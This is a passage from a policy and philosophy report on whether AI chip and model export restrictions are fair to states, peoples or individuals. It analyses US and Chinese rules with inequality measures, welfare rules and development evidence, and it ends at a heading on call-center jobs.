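# Nations or individuals: whose fairness counts in global restrictions on AI

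## AI restrictions and the parties they may treat unfairly

An AI restriction is a rule that limits who may obtain AI chips, train large models or use the most capable ones. The United States began restricting exports of high-end AI chips to China in October 2022, and China has since drafted limits of its own. Governments usually give national security as the reason. But the rules also affect countries they don't target, many of them latecomer states, which had no leading AI industry when the restrictions began. Critics call some of these rules unfair, but it is often unclear whether they mean unfair to a state, a people or individuals.

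The same rule can look quite different depending on whether fairness is owed to nations or to individuals. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports to all but 18 countries, according to The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders*. Kenya was not one of the 18, so the rule meant a loss for Kenyan industry. A company planning a data center in Nairobi would have needed an American licence, or an exception, to fill it with the best processors. A Kenyan lab hoping to train a large model in Swahili would have had to rent computing power abroad or train a smaller model.

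Now take a farmer near Kitale who photographs a sick maize plant and asks an app what is wrong with it, or her daughter, who practises algebra with a chatbot. Neither of them was ever going to buy such a processor. The app sends the photograph to a model in a data center on another continent, and as long as that data center serves Kenyan customers, the rule takes nothing out of the farmer's hands. (Over ten years this could change. A country without an AI industry may end up with apps that handle its languages badly, from foreign firms that can raise their prices or leave. Or it may not matter much.)

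Both accounts are accurate. Two people could accept both and still disagree about whether the rule was fair, because one is thinking of Kenya and the other of the farmer. They disagree about the unit of fairness, which is the kind of party whose gains, losses and claims determine whether a rule is fair.

### Restrictions on chips, on access and on training

A large AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. Training is the process that finds these weights. According to The Cairo Review, it takes tens of thousands of top-end chips running for weeks or months, and OpenAI's GPT-4 cost over $100 million, including research and staff. Answering one more question with the finished model costs almost nothing. Most users never have the file itself. They use the model on the developer's servers through a website, an app or an application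 programming interface (API), which connects other companies' software to the model. A government can therefore restrict the chips, the training or the finished model.

The Trump administration rescinded the Diffusion Rule, which mainly restricted chips, in May 2025 and promised a replacement. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* suggested that the new version might impose a stricter worldwide licensing regime, place controls on smuggling hotspots in Southeast Asia, or drop the exceptions for small purchases. Those exceptions hardly matter to a rich country, but they may be the only part of the rule that matters to a university in a poor country that wants a few hundred processors.

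The Diffusion Rule added to older chip controls, which began with the October 2022 restrictions on China. Later revisions covered more types of chip and, as The Cairo Review notes, some Middle Eastern countries, including Lebanon, Libya and Syria. A policy aimed mainly at China could therefore prevent a university in Beirut from obtaining the best processors.

Restrictions on access cut people off from a finished model. The clearest case began on June 12, 2026, and lasted less than three weeks. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that day to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, were now under export controls. The letter, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the same day, covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons inside it. It therefore applied to an American in Nairobi,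 a Kenyan engineer on a work visa in Ohio and, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic argued that it could not comply without switching the models off for everyone, and it switched them off late that evening. Its less powerful models stayed available.

An official told Axios that the administration had acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and complained that it had seen no detailed written support for the government's position. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after a security review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported that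 Anthropic planned to begin restoring access on July 1.

That order has ended, but it is hard to tell what has replaced it. Its legal basis was doubtful too because, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the export category for model weights was supposed to come from the Diffusion Rule, which the administration had already thrown out. In early August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for developers of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) but declined to publish it, so a latecomer state can hardly contest its terms. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and whether it stops a company from sharing a model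 with a foreign government.

Access may also come to depend on a user's country. Stan (2026) reported in *China pitches free AI for the developing world* that governments at the G7 summit in June 2026 discussed opening leading American models to "trusted partners", while China was offering cheap or free models to the developing world.

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with permission. The official text, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, puts 23 of the 40 under AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. It excludes technology that is already public as open source or in academic papers. The public could comment until November 15. Although the list is still a draft, companies have had to register with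 the commerce ministry before exporting anything on it since the day of the announcement.

In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, by Xie and Huang (2026) of the state news agency, a commerce ministry spokesperson explains what counts as exporting a model. Installing a restricted model locally abroad counts because the technology leaves China, though a company that installs it in its own overseas cloud can get an automatic licence. Serving foreigners through an API, an app or a website does not count. For Kenya this would produce the same split as the Diffusion Rule. The farmer's app could keep calling a restricted Chinese model, but a supplier would need Beijing's permission to install the model on a Kenyan ministry's own servers.

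The spokesperson added that most AI technology would stay free to export and that the policy targeted no particular country. The spokesperson also said that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China has promoted, would get easier terms for joint projects. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the plan as a move in the contest with Washington. Both accounts could be true, but in either case the easier terms would go to states, so whether a person benefits would depend on where they live.

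A worldwide cap on AI training is still only a proposal. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model, and track AI chips to check compliance. People could keep using today's safe AI applications. The cap would be even-handed in that the same limit would apply to everyone, but a country whose companies had already trained large models would start with the experience, the staff and perhaps the models themselves. A latecomer would lack these advantages and have no lawful way to catch up at that scale.

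### States, peoples and individuals

"Kenya loses" can mean, among other things, that the Kenyan state loses. A state is the organised government and legal order of a territory, able to decide and act. In *Global Justice and the Role of the State*, Ronzoni and Valentini distinguish two views of it. On the institutional view, a state is a set of rules and practices, including a legislature, courts, an army and a civil service. On the agential view, it is an actor that forms aims and carries them out, as when people say that Russia annexed Crimea. The difference matters because only an agent can owe a duty or hold a right. A market is also an institution, but it has no central body that makes decisions, so it makes no sense to say that the chip market owes Kenya anything.

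A people, or nation, is a group with a shared political or cultural life, with or without its own state. The Kurds, for example, live across several states and govern none of them. Export rules classify by country and citizenship, so they have no category for a people without a state. Yet if the only companies able to train large models have no interest in Kurdish, the loss falls on Kurdish speakers across Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Syria, and it will not appear in those states' trade figures.

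Individuals in the same country may have little in common in their interests, as with a farmer and an investor in a Nairobi data center. National totals hide these differences. If a restriction wipes out the investor's profits but doesn't affect the farmer, national income falls by the same amount as if the restriction had taken that sum from ten thousand farms.

Many philosophers accept normative individualism, the view that only individuals ultimately matter morally for their own sake, so any claim on behalf of a group must rest on the claims of individuals. Ronzoni and Valentini find this view on both sides of the debate about global justice, among those who think state borders are irrelevant to the basic principles of justice and among those who think they are important. The view is compatible with group rights. A chess club can have a right to its meeting room, which a normative individualist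 will explain by the members' freedom to associate. The same kind of explanation might work for a state, though people do not join states as they join clubs, and philosophers dispute what a state must do for its citizens to earn any rights.

The rest of this report also relies on the distinction between harming and wronging someone. Harming someone means making them worse off, while wronging them means breaching a duty owed to them. An act often does both, but a bakery that draws customers away from the shop next door by selling better bread harms the shop's owner without wronging her. A man who borrows his neighbour's car without asking, then returns it washed and with a full tank, wrongs the neighbour but does no harm.

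AI restrictions can also harm a party without wronging it, or the reverse. If the United States owed nobody its chips, the Diffusion Rule might have harmed the Nairobi company without wronging anyone. If the United States had promised to consult Kenya, failed to do so, and then issued a rule that happened to leave Kenyans better off, Kenya would have had a fair complaint despite losing nothing. Whether a restriction harms someone also depends on the baseline. The company is worse off than it would have been with free trade in chips, but better off than if nobody had invented them.

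### Who has the claim, whose welfare counts and who must act

Ronzoni and Valentini use a fairly narrow idea of justice, in which one party owes a duty to another who has a matching right. Charity differs on this view because a donor who gives to one good cause does not violate the rights of the others. A principle of global justice then has four elements: a right-holder, a duty-bearer, the object the right-holder can claim, and the ground for the claim. The object can be a good, such as income or schooling, or a say in the decision.

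Here is the Diffusion Rule with the places filled in three ways. Defenders of each unit of fairness might make these claims, though none is obviously sound.

| Right-holder | Object | Duty-bearer | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Kenyan state | A hearing, and the same terms as the 18 exempted countries | The US government | The equal standing of states |
| Kenyans as a people | Room to build technology in their own languages and under their own control | The states and companies that control the chips | The right of nations to govern themselves |
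| The farmer near Kitale | Tools good enough to help her make a decent living | The Kenyan government first, then foreign governments and AI companies | The entitlement of every person to the means of running her own life |

These claims call for different remedies. A guarantee from Washington that Kenyan customers could always access American models would largely meet the farmer's claim but do nothing for the state's. Adding Kenya to the list of exempted countries would satisfy the state, but the farmer might notice no change, particularly if the new chips went to a bank in Nairobi.

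The party with a claim to fair treatment may not be the party whose welfare is at stake. Suppose someone promises a neighbour to drive her father to the hospital, and then forgets. The father misses his appointment, but the neighbour is the one who can complain of a broken promise, because the promise was made to her. Similarly, Kenya's government might hold the claim to fair terms on chips even if the claim mattered only for the sake of Kenyans' incomes and schooling. So an economist who measures only what happens to poor households can still accept that states have claims, and a diplomat who talks only about Kenya's rights may care only about its farmers. An aid agency can also rank policies by their effect on the poorest without taking a view on who owes what to whom.

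The order of June 2026 shows how hard it can be to decide who has to act. The US government wrote the order, and Anthropic switched off the models. An American teacher in Ohio lost access to Fable 5 although the order never barred her from using it, so if anyone owed her continued service, it was the company. A developer in Nairobi whose app ran on the same model could blame the order. If the Kenyan government had built its farm advice service on that app without a substitute ready, a farmer who relied on the service would have a complaint against the Kenyan government.

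Sometimes no existing agent can be held responsible for correcting an unfair distribution. Ronzoni and Valentini discuss the philosopher Saladin Meckled-Garcia's argument that no existing agent could secure equal shares for everyone on earth, so principles that demand equal shares are incomplete. They grant that, strictly speaking, nobody has a right to such shares today. But they reply that people can still judge the situation regrettable and are obliged to do what they can towards building institutions that could correct it. This reply also applies to AI. A Kenyan pupil may be worse off because companies in two countries make nearly all the frontier models, even if no single government has wronged her. Responsibility is easier to assign for a particular export order, because somebody signed it.

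## Measuring a restriction's effects by country and by person

In the debate over globalization around 2000, economists with access to much the same data disagreed about whether the gap between rich and poor countries was growing or shrinking. In *Competing Concepts of Inequality in the Globalization Debate* (2004), Martin Ravallion of the World Bank traced part of the disagreement to a value judgement about whether to give equal weight to each country or to each person. Anyone measuring the fairness of an AI restriction has to make the same choice.

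### Milanovic's three concepts

In *Global Income Inequality in Numbers* (2013), the economist Branko Milanovic distinguishes three concepts of world inequality. Concept 1 compares countries' average incomes and counts each country once, as the UN General Assembly does, so Luxembourg matters as much as China. Concept 2 also uses averages but weights each country by its population, as if everyone in China earned the Chinese average. Concept 3 ranks everyone in the world by their own income.

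Milanovic measures all three with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Concept 1 inequality was stable from 1960 to 1980 and then rose until about 2000, because rich countries grew faster on average than poor ones. Concept 2 inequality fell during those same two decades, because China, and later India, started very poor and grew very fast. Critics of globalization tended to quote Concept 1 and its defenders Concept 2. (The defenders' figure leaned heavily on one country. As Ravallion notes, most of the decline disappears if China and India drop out of the calculation, and China matters most.)

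Milanovic has argued for counting countries equally because countries make policies, which makes them the natural unit for comparing policies. Ravallion replies that people care about policies because of their effects on people, and that stagnation in a small country can't cancel out growth in China. Ravallion seems right when the aim is to judge a rule's effects. If an export control lowered incomes in Nigeria by 5% and raised them in Malta by 5%, an unweighted average would show no change.

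Concepts 1 and 2 rely mainly on national accounts, while Concept 3 relies mainly on household surveys (Milanovic 2007). In 2008, surveys covered 97% of people in the rich world but only 75% in Africa, and the countries without surveys were nearly all poor. So a restriction's effects on individuals are hardest to measure for some of the people whose incomes most affect the answer.

### Splitting inequality into two parts

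It is often useful to know how much of the world's inequality lies between countries and how much lies inside them. The Gini coefficient is awkward for this because, as Ravallion (2018), in *What might explain today's conflicting narratives on global inequality?*, points out, its parts add up exactly only when the income ranges of the groups don't overlap. The Theil index, named after the econometrician Henri Theil, always splits cleanly:

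T = Σ s_c ln(ȳ_c/ȳ) + Σ s_c T_c

Here T is total inequality, and Σ denotes a sum over all countries. For each country c, s_c is its share of world income and ȳ_c is its mean income. The mean income of the world is ȳ, and ln is the natural logarithm. T_c is inequality inside the country, which is the sum of each person's share of the country's income multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of that person's income to ȳ_c.

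The first sum is the between-country part. If every country has the same mean income, each ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so this part is 0. The second sum is the within-country part, an average of the inequality within each country in which richer and larger economies count for more. The same split works for other groups, and *Interpreting the Caste-based Earning Gaps in the Indian Labour Market* (2021) uses it to study earnings in India.

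In *The Young Person's Guide to the Theil Index*, Conceição and Ferreira (2000) divide 108 countries into a richer and a poorer half. In 1970 the richer half had 36% of the people and 82% of the income, which makes the between-group part of the Theil index 0.46. They also quote the economist Amartya Sen's criticism that the index is "an arbitrary formula". According to *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures* (2026), no other index splits in this way with income shares as weights, but a close relative, the mean log deviation, splits with population shares. Milanovic (2024) uses the mean log deviation in *The Three Eras of Global Inequality 1820–2020* and finds that the between-country part began to fall at the end of the twentieth century and was still falling in 2018–20.

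### A restriction in two invented countries

In this example, the world has two countries, a large one, L, with 100 people and a small one, S, with 10. A restriction keeps new AI chips out of L. Investors there lose money, while some low-paid workers keep jobs that software would have replaced. The owners of a data center in S gain L's customers, but the data center raises electricity prices, which hurts the poor in S. The incomes below are in dollars a day and are adjusted for prices.

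| Group | People | Income before | Income after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-off in L | 20 | 50 | 40 |
| Poor in L | 80 | 5 | 6 |
| Better-off in S | 2 | 30 | 40 |
| Poor in S | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Mean income falls by 8.6% in L, from $14 to $12.80, and rises by 12% in S, from $10 to $11.20. The average of the two changes, counting the countries equally, is a gain of 1.7%. But total income across both countries falls by 7.2%, from $1,500 to $1,392. The mean income of the 88 poor people rises by 16.4%, from $5 to about $5.82.

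Measuring a restriction's effects by person instead of by country can therefore reverse the conclusion. L's government could complain of a serious loss while most of L's citizens could say they were better off.

The 1.7% gain is flimsy, though. L loses $1.20 per person and S gains the same amount, so the simple average of the two countries' mean incomes stays at $12. The gain appears only because $1.20 is a larger percentage of S's smaller income.

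Inequality falls on every one of Milanovic's concepts. The countries' mean incomes move closer together, with or without population weights, and the Gini coefficient for all 110 people drops from 0.51 to 0.44. On the Theil index, the between-country part goes from 0.004 to 0.001 and the within-country part from 0.600 to 0.443. The between-country part is tiny because the two countries began with similar means. (The real world looks quite different. In the estimates that Ravallion reviewed in 2018, inequality between countries made up the bulk of the total.)

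But the within-country part drops only because inequality inside L falls, from 0.615 to 0.428. Inside S it rises from 0.382 to 0.615, which leaves S as unequal as L was at the start, with a fifth of its people earning ten times as much as everyone else. The rise in S barely affects the total because S has only about 8% of the world's income. If the two countries are weighted equally, average inequality within countries rises from 0.498 to 0.522.

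Inequality can also fall without anyone becoming better off. Suppose the restriction had cut the incomes of L's better-off from $50 to $40 and done nothing else. The Theil index for the whole world would still have fallen, from 0.60 to 0.50. The philosopher Derek Parfit described what he called the Levelling Down Objection, which is that if inequality is bad in itself, making the better-off worse off must be an improvement in one respect, even when it helps nobody. Many people find that absurd. One way to avoid the problem is to measure how well each person is doing instead of the gaps between people.

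### Four rules for individuals

Even after measuring how each person is doing, we still have to decide how to combine the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) sets out several rankings based on individuals. These rankings produce different assessments of the restriction when applied to the figures for L and S.

| Rule | Effect of the restriction | Result |
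|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Sum of well-being rises by 8.9 | Passes |
| Priority to the worse off | Weighted sum rises by 3.9 | Passes |
| Sufficiency, threshold $5 | People below the threshold go from 0 to 8 | Fails |
| Sufficiency, threshold $6 | People below the threshold go from 88 to 8 | Passes |
| Maximin | Lowest income falls from $5 to $4 | Fails |

**Total welfare** is the utilitarian rule of adding up everyone's well-being and choosing the option with the larger sum. *From Benefit-Cost Analysis to Social Welfare* explains that this calculation assumes extra income adds less to a person's well-being as they get richer. A simple model sets well-being equal to the natural logarithm of income, so that a 10% raise does as much for a poor person as for a rich one. In this model, the 80 poor people in L gain 14.6 units in total and the two better-off people in S gain 0.6, while the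 better-off in L lose 4.5 and the poor in S lose 1.8. The restriction therefore raises total welfare even though it reduces total income by 7.2%.

**Priority to the worse off**, or prioritarianism, adds a further weight. Before adding up the well-being numbers, a prioritarian puts each through a function that rises ever more slowly, so a gain of the same size counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. The table uses the square root, which is only one possibility. (The 3.9 is on a different scale from the 8.9, so only the signs are comparable.)

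The restriction passes a rule designed to favour the worse off, even though it makes some of the poorest people poorer, because many more of them gain. Eighty people go from $5 to $6 and eight go from $5 to $4. Leaving the better-off aside, the restriction fails only if each loss counts for more than ten times as much as each gain. A loss counts for about 1.2 times as much with plain logarithms, and about 1.3 times when the square root is also applied. A prioritarian would need a much steeper function to reject the restriction.

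**A sufficiency threshold** is a level of well-being that counts as enough. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Roger Crisp, gains and losses below the threshold have absolute priority, and those above it only break ties. If $5 a day is enough, nobody in L or S is below the threshold before the restriction and eight people are below it afterward, so the restriction fails whatever it does for the others. If $6 is enough, all 88 poor people start below the threshold and 80 of them reach it. With the same well-being function as before, the result flips at a threshold of a little over $5.10. Probably nobody knows what counts as enough to within ten cents, so a government relying on this rule would need to test a range of thresholds before announcing a result.

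Under **maximin**, the best distribution is the one that gives the most to the person who has least. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* gives the example of food, which is justly distributed if whoever gets the least gets as much as possible. In the example of L and S, the restriction fails this test because the lowest income falls from $5 to $4, due to the eight people in S. It would fail even if the incomes of L's 80 poor people rose to $60.

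The usual objection is that this goes too far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises it against leximin, which works like maximin but settles ties by looking at the next-worst-off person. Suppose Darsh and a large group of other people have the same serious chronic illness, and Darsh also has headaches that make him a little worse off than the others. A pill can either cure the others of the illness or stop Darsh's headaches from getting slightly worse. Leximin requires giving the pill to Darsh, however large the group.

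That is a good objection to maximin as a general rule, but it doesn't justify ignoring the eight people in S. Each loses a fifth of a $5 daily income, which is much worse than a headache. One can think their loss should block the restriction, or at least that somebody should compensate them, without thinking that the smallest loss to the poorest person always comes first.

They also have a complaint that none of these rules captures. The 80 poor people in L and the eight in S began with the same income, but the restriction helped the first group and hurt the second. Ravallion calls such differences horizontal inequality, as opposed to vertical inequality between people at different income levels. Standard measures ignore which person has which income. If eight of the poor in L had lost the dollar and the eight in S had gained one, the total for all 110 people would be the same under every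 rule in the table, though people in S would surely feel differently about the restriction.

Horizontal losses of this kind can be large even when averages barely change. Ravallion describes estimates he and Shaohua Chen made of the effects of China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Mean household income rose and inequality hardly changed, but rural families tended to lose and urban families to gain, and farm households in the northeast lost noticeably. A study of an AI restriction that reported only the mean and the Gini coefficient could miss a similar pattern.

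Real figures on world inequality also depend on the choice of rule. According to Ravallion, the claim that global inequality has fallen since 1990 holds under some reasonable assumptions and fails under others. It fails if the measure gives the poorest people a very high weight, counts gaps in dollars rather than in proportion, or judges how people fare relative to their compatriots.

### What income figures leave out

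A person with $5 a day in L may not be as well off as a person with $5 a day in S, though they have so far been counted as equal. Ravallion notes that belonging to a country can affect people's welfare separately from their own income, for example through public services or help in a bad year. In *Global Inequality when Unequal Countries Create Unequal People* (2019), he reports evidence that living in a richer country has a value of its own. When this value is included, global inequality is far higher than the usual estimates, though it has still been falling since 1990.

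This gives some support to counting countries as well as people, but not to counting all countries equally. In the example, weighting L and S equally would count each person in S ten times as much as each person in L. Ravallion suggests a hybrid weight, which multiplies a country's population by a factor for how much membership matters there. He thinks it extremely unlikely that the right factors would give all countries equal weight.

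In *Some reflections on the social welfare bases*, Brandolini and Carta also look for a middle way, constructing a family of global inequality indices that runs from a cosmopolitan view to a nationalist one. But *Unequal inequality aversion within and among countries and generations* shows that a single welfare function can treat inequality within countries as worse than inequality between them only in a limited way.

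Some of the most important effects of AI restrictions on a country may not show up in anyone's income, at least for a while. Suppose S's data center runs on software from a single company in L, and S's total income has risen from $100 to $112 a day. If the company then raises its price by $12 a day, the whole gain is gone. Yet before the price rise, S's income would have looked the same with five competing suppliers, any of which it could drop. Annual figures are also a poor measure of sudden interruptions. The American order of June 2026 might barely change a country's yearly income but could matter a great deal to a ministry that relied on one of the models.

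National income figures can also miss a loss of technical capacity. If the engineers who know how to run a computing cluster leave for bank jobs at the same pay, national income doesn't change. But the country has lost people who could have built a substitute when a foreign supplier withdrew, and training new ones may take years.

Bargaining power is even harder to fit into a sum of individual incomes, because it is relative. If S can threaten to take its business elsewhere, L's company has less room to dictate terms. One side's gain in leverage is the other's loss, so a world total would show no change. Seeing the change requires looking at S and L as separate parties, and their governments usually do the negotiating.

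A state-based view has a reason to count a country's bargaining power separately from effects on individual citizens. No citizen owns a share of that power or could take one abroad. It belongs to the country's organised institutions, and without it the government may be unable to carry out decisions its citizens have made. The same is true of the ability to run a computing cluster or replace a foreign supplier.

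A defender of individual accounting can accept most of this and still object to a separate entry for "lost capacity". If losing engineers today means worse or more expensive apps in ten years, that loss already belongs in a forecast of people's future incomes, and a separate entry would count it twice. A government with more leverage also may not use that leverage for the people who need help. S's government could use its bargaining power to get better terms for the data center's two owners without lowering the price of electricity.

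One way to test whether anything remains after the forecast is to imagine that S had a universally trusted guarantee of the best AI models at a fixed low price forever. If S would then lose nothing by being unable to build its own, technical capacity and independence mattered only as a kind of insurance for its people. Anyone who thinks S would still lose something must believe that control over one's own technology matters apart from its effect on incomes. No income survey, however good, could settle that disagreement.

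## What is known about the effects on latecomer economies and poor people

Economists have measured how closely poor people's incomes follow national growth, what an AI tutor did for pupils in Sierra Leone, and how many people work in call centers. None of that work measures the effect of an AI restriction. That would require comparing countries under a restriction with similar countries free of it, which is hard to do with the recent rules. The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule before most of it took effect. The order of June 2026 lasted less than three weeks, and because Anthropic switched its newest models off for everyone, no unaffected country was left for comparison. The chip controls on China have lasted for years, but so much else has changed in the Chinese economy since 2022 that their effect is hard to isolate.

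Any estimate of a restriction's effects has to start with a guess about how much it changes what people in a country can buy or use. Evidence on economic growth and on AI in general can then suggest how much that change matters to them.

### What a latecomer state could lose

Most latecomer states would probably lose little at present if they were barred from training frontier models, since few of them could pay for one. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* argues that developing countries can benefit from AI without building "trillion-dollar, all-purpose models", but that they must adapt imported AI to their own languages, institutions and data. This usually means training an existing model a little further on local material, which takes far less computing power than training one from scratch. A cap on the largest training runs would not affect this work, but a restriction on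 chips could stop it if there were no exception for small purchases.

How much a country loses when a restriction stops a data center depends on who would have paid for it. In *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, Grigorian (2026) of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, points out that high public debt leaves many governments little room for costly AI industrial policies, and that the full budget cost of these policies is often poorly measured. If Kenya had attracted a data center to Nairobi with a ten-year tax holiday and cheap electricity, a restriction that stopped the project might have saved the treasury money. If private investors had been ready to fund the whole project and pay tax, Kenya would have lost both the investment and the revenue, but an estimate of "lost investment" would be the same in both cases.

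Even a profitable data center may do little for most households. The World Bank warns that growth driven by extractive industries often has weak links to jobs and household incomes, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria's Economic Growth Insufficient to Reduce Poverty* (2026). A data center is probably similar to a mine because it uses expensive imported equipment and has a small permanent staff.

The effect on skills is harder to assess. In *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), the World Bank says gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutional quality threaten to leave developing countries behind. A chip restriction adds another obstacle, though it may not be the most important one. A university without reliable electricity would gain little from an export licence. But engineers learn to run computing clusters partly by running them, so a restriction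 can prolong an existing skills shortage.

Governments have some control over the remaining channel, dependence on foreign suppliers. The *World Development Report* advises countries to make sure that national systems can work with several platforms and providers. If Kenya's farm advice service had a second provider ready, it could keep running with little trouble under an order like the one of June 2026.

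### Where the extreme poor live and whether growth reaches them

About 824 million people, or 10.1% of the world's population, lived in extreme poverty in 2024, according to the World Bank (2026). Extreme poverty here means living on less than $3.00 a day, adjusted for price differences between countries. The projected rate for 2026 is 9.8%. The rate is below 5% in every region except sub-Saharan Africa and the region made up of the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan. The United Nations' *No poverty* reports that 71% of the world's extremely poor people live in sub-Saharan Africa.

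*Education and urbanization alone may not end global extreme poverty*, a World Bank team's study of household surveys from 154 economies, reports that people in extreme poverty increasingly live in rural areas and in fragile economies, and that many are young or have little schooling. The World Bank's *WBG Poverty and Inequality Update Fall 2025* (2025) projects that half of them will live in fragile African states by 2030.

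China, the main target of American chip controls, has almost nobody below the $3-a-day poverty line. The World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon* describes a fall from about a billion such people in 1990 to close to zero by 2015, though many Chinese people are still poor by a higher standard. The controls could therefore greatly harm the Chinese state and its companies without directly affecting the extreme poor. They would affect a villager in Malawi only indirectly, if at all, for example through slower growth there or a worse app.

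Development economists have long studied how much a slowdown in growth would matter to someone like that villager. *Growth Is Good for the Poor* (2002), by the World Bank economists David Dollar and Aart Kraay, examined 92 countries over four decades and found that when a country's average income grew by 10%, the average income of its poorest fifth typically grew by about 10% too. *Growth Still Is Good for the Poor* (2013), by Dollar, Kraay and Tatjana Kleineberg, covered 118 countries and found the same for the poorest fifth and the poorest two-fifths. This was because the share of income going to these groups changed little on average, and the changes had no systematic connection with growth.

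If this held everywhere, it would remove much of the practical conflict between judging a restriction by country and judging it by person. A restriction that cost Malawi 1% of its income would cost its poor about 1% of theirs. (The poor would still lose fewer dollars than the rich, but they have fewer to spare.)

In *Is Economic Growth Good for the Poor?* (2008), James Foster and Miguel Székely questioned the result using 144 household surveys from 20 countries. Instead of the average income of the poorest fifth, they used averages for the whole population that give extra weight to low incomes. These averages rose when ordinary average income rose, but by a smaller percentage. The two findings can both be true because people near the top of the poorest fifth have more income and so contribute more to its average. The very poorest can fall behind without changing that average much.

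A pattern that is reliable across a hundred countries can still have many exceptions, and Africa has recently been one. In sub-Saharan Africa, poorer households' consumption grew by a larger percentage than richer households' between 2000 and 2019, according to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*. Between 2019 and 2025, growth among the poorest was close to zero.

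The same article compares the daily consumption of the average person in the world, which rose from $13 in 1990 to $22 in 2026, with that of the average person in extreme poverty, which rose from $1.80 to $1.95. This comparison exaggerates the problem because people leave the second group once they get above $3 a day, so its average could not exceed $3 however much poor people's consumption grew. The regional figures are better evidence that growth has stopped reaching the poorest Africans.

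African growth was already slow. The World Bank projects growth per head of 1.8% for sub-Saharan Africa in 2026, allAfrica reported. At that rate, the income of a woman living on $2 a day would take about 23 years to reach $3.

If an AI restriction reduced that growth by a tenth of a percentage point every year for a decade, and her income followed the national average, she would end the decade with about two cents a day less than without the restriction. The tenth of a point is invented to give a sense of scale, and the true figure could easily be smaller or larger. Any one person might not notice the loss, but it could affect hundreds of millions of people.

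### Gains from AI that a country did not build

People can also gain or lose from AI directly, rather than through national growth. Some of the best evidence of a gain in a poor country comes from a trial in Sierra Leone, which built neither the AI model used nor the chips. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial, which involved 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classrooms at 12 junior secondary schools. The researchers randomly chose half the classrooms in each school and grade to use Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Gemini, in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned these lessons, pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, and the teacher led a discussion afterward. The other classrooms had ordinary lessons.

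Scores in the Gemini classrooms rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the others. That would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and Google equates it with more than a year of typical progress in poorer countries. The figure includes every pupil in the Gemini classrooms, even those who used the tutor less than the researchers had asked.

Google made the product it was testing, which is a reason for caution. But the researchers published their analysis plan in advance, and an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. The uncertainty of the estimate is a bigger concern. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

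Stronger pupils gained most. The benefit grew by about 0.2 for each additional standard deviation in a pupil's starting score. Taken at face value, this means that a pupil one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, while a pupil equally far below it gained about 0.06. Teachers mentioned gaps in reading and digital skills, which might explain part of the difference. The tutor would look much less successful to a government that gave priority to the pupils furthest behind than to one that judged it by its average effect.

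The trial shows that Sierra Leonean pupils can benefit from a foreign model, so they could in principle lose something if a restriction took it away. It doesn't show how much, because pupils used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro after that, and the researchers didn't try a weaker or cheaper model. Pupils would lose very little from a ban on exporting the newest model if an older one teaches fractions almost as well, but they would lose the whole benefit if Google had to withdraw from the country.

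Higher test scores may not lead to higher incomes, either. The World Bank study of 154 economies found that sub-Saharan Africa made gains in schooling and urbanization comparable to South Asia's, but its poverty fell very little. These associations don't prove that schooling failed to help. One plausible explanation is a shortage of productive jobs for people who had finished school. If so, the same shortage would limit how much a better tutor could raise incomes.

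Most poor people do not use generative AI tools yet. *From predictions to practice* (NL4WorldBank, 2026) reports that the spread of generative AI is well underway in high-income countries and beginning in middle-income ones, but has barely started in low-income ones. In Sierra Leone, 69% of pupils in the Gemini classrooms used the tutor for at least 12 hours, which surprised the researchers because voluntary take-up of new tools and programs often stays around 5%. These pupils had trained teachers and time for the tutor in their timetable, which teenagers who try a chatbot on their own do not have.

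The most useful AI for the farmer near Kitale may be fairly modest. The *World Development Report* uses the term "small AI" for low-cost tools that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones where electricity and internet access are limited. It also reports that AI is already speeding up medical screening and giving farmers more accurate weather forecasts. These are examples of use, and a more accurate forecast helps only if the farmer can act on it, say by delaying planting. If tools like these run on small models that anyone can download, a restriction on frontier models might not affect them for years.

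### Call-center jobs

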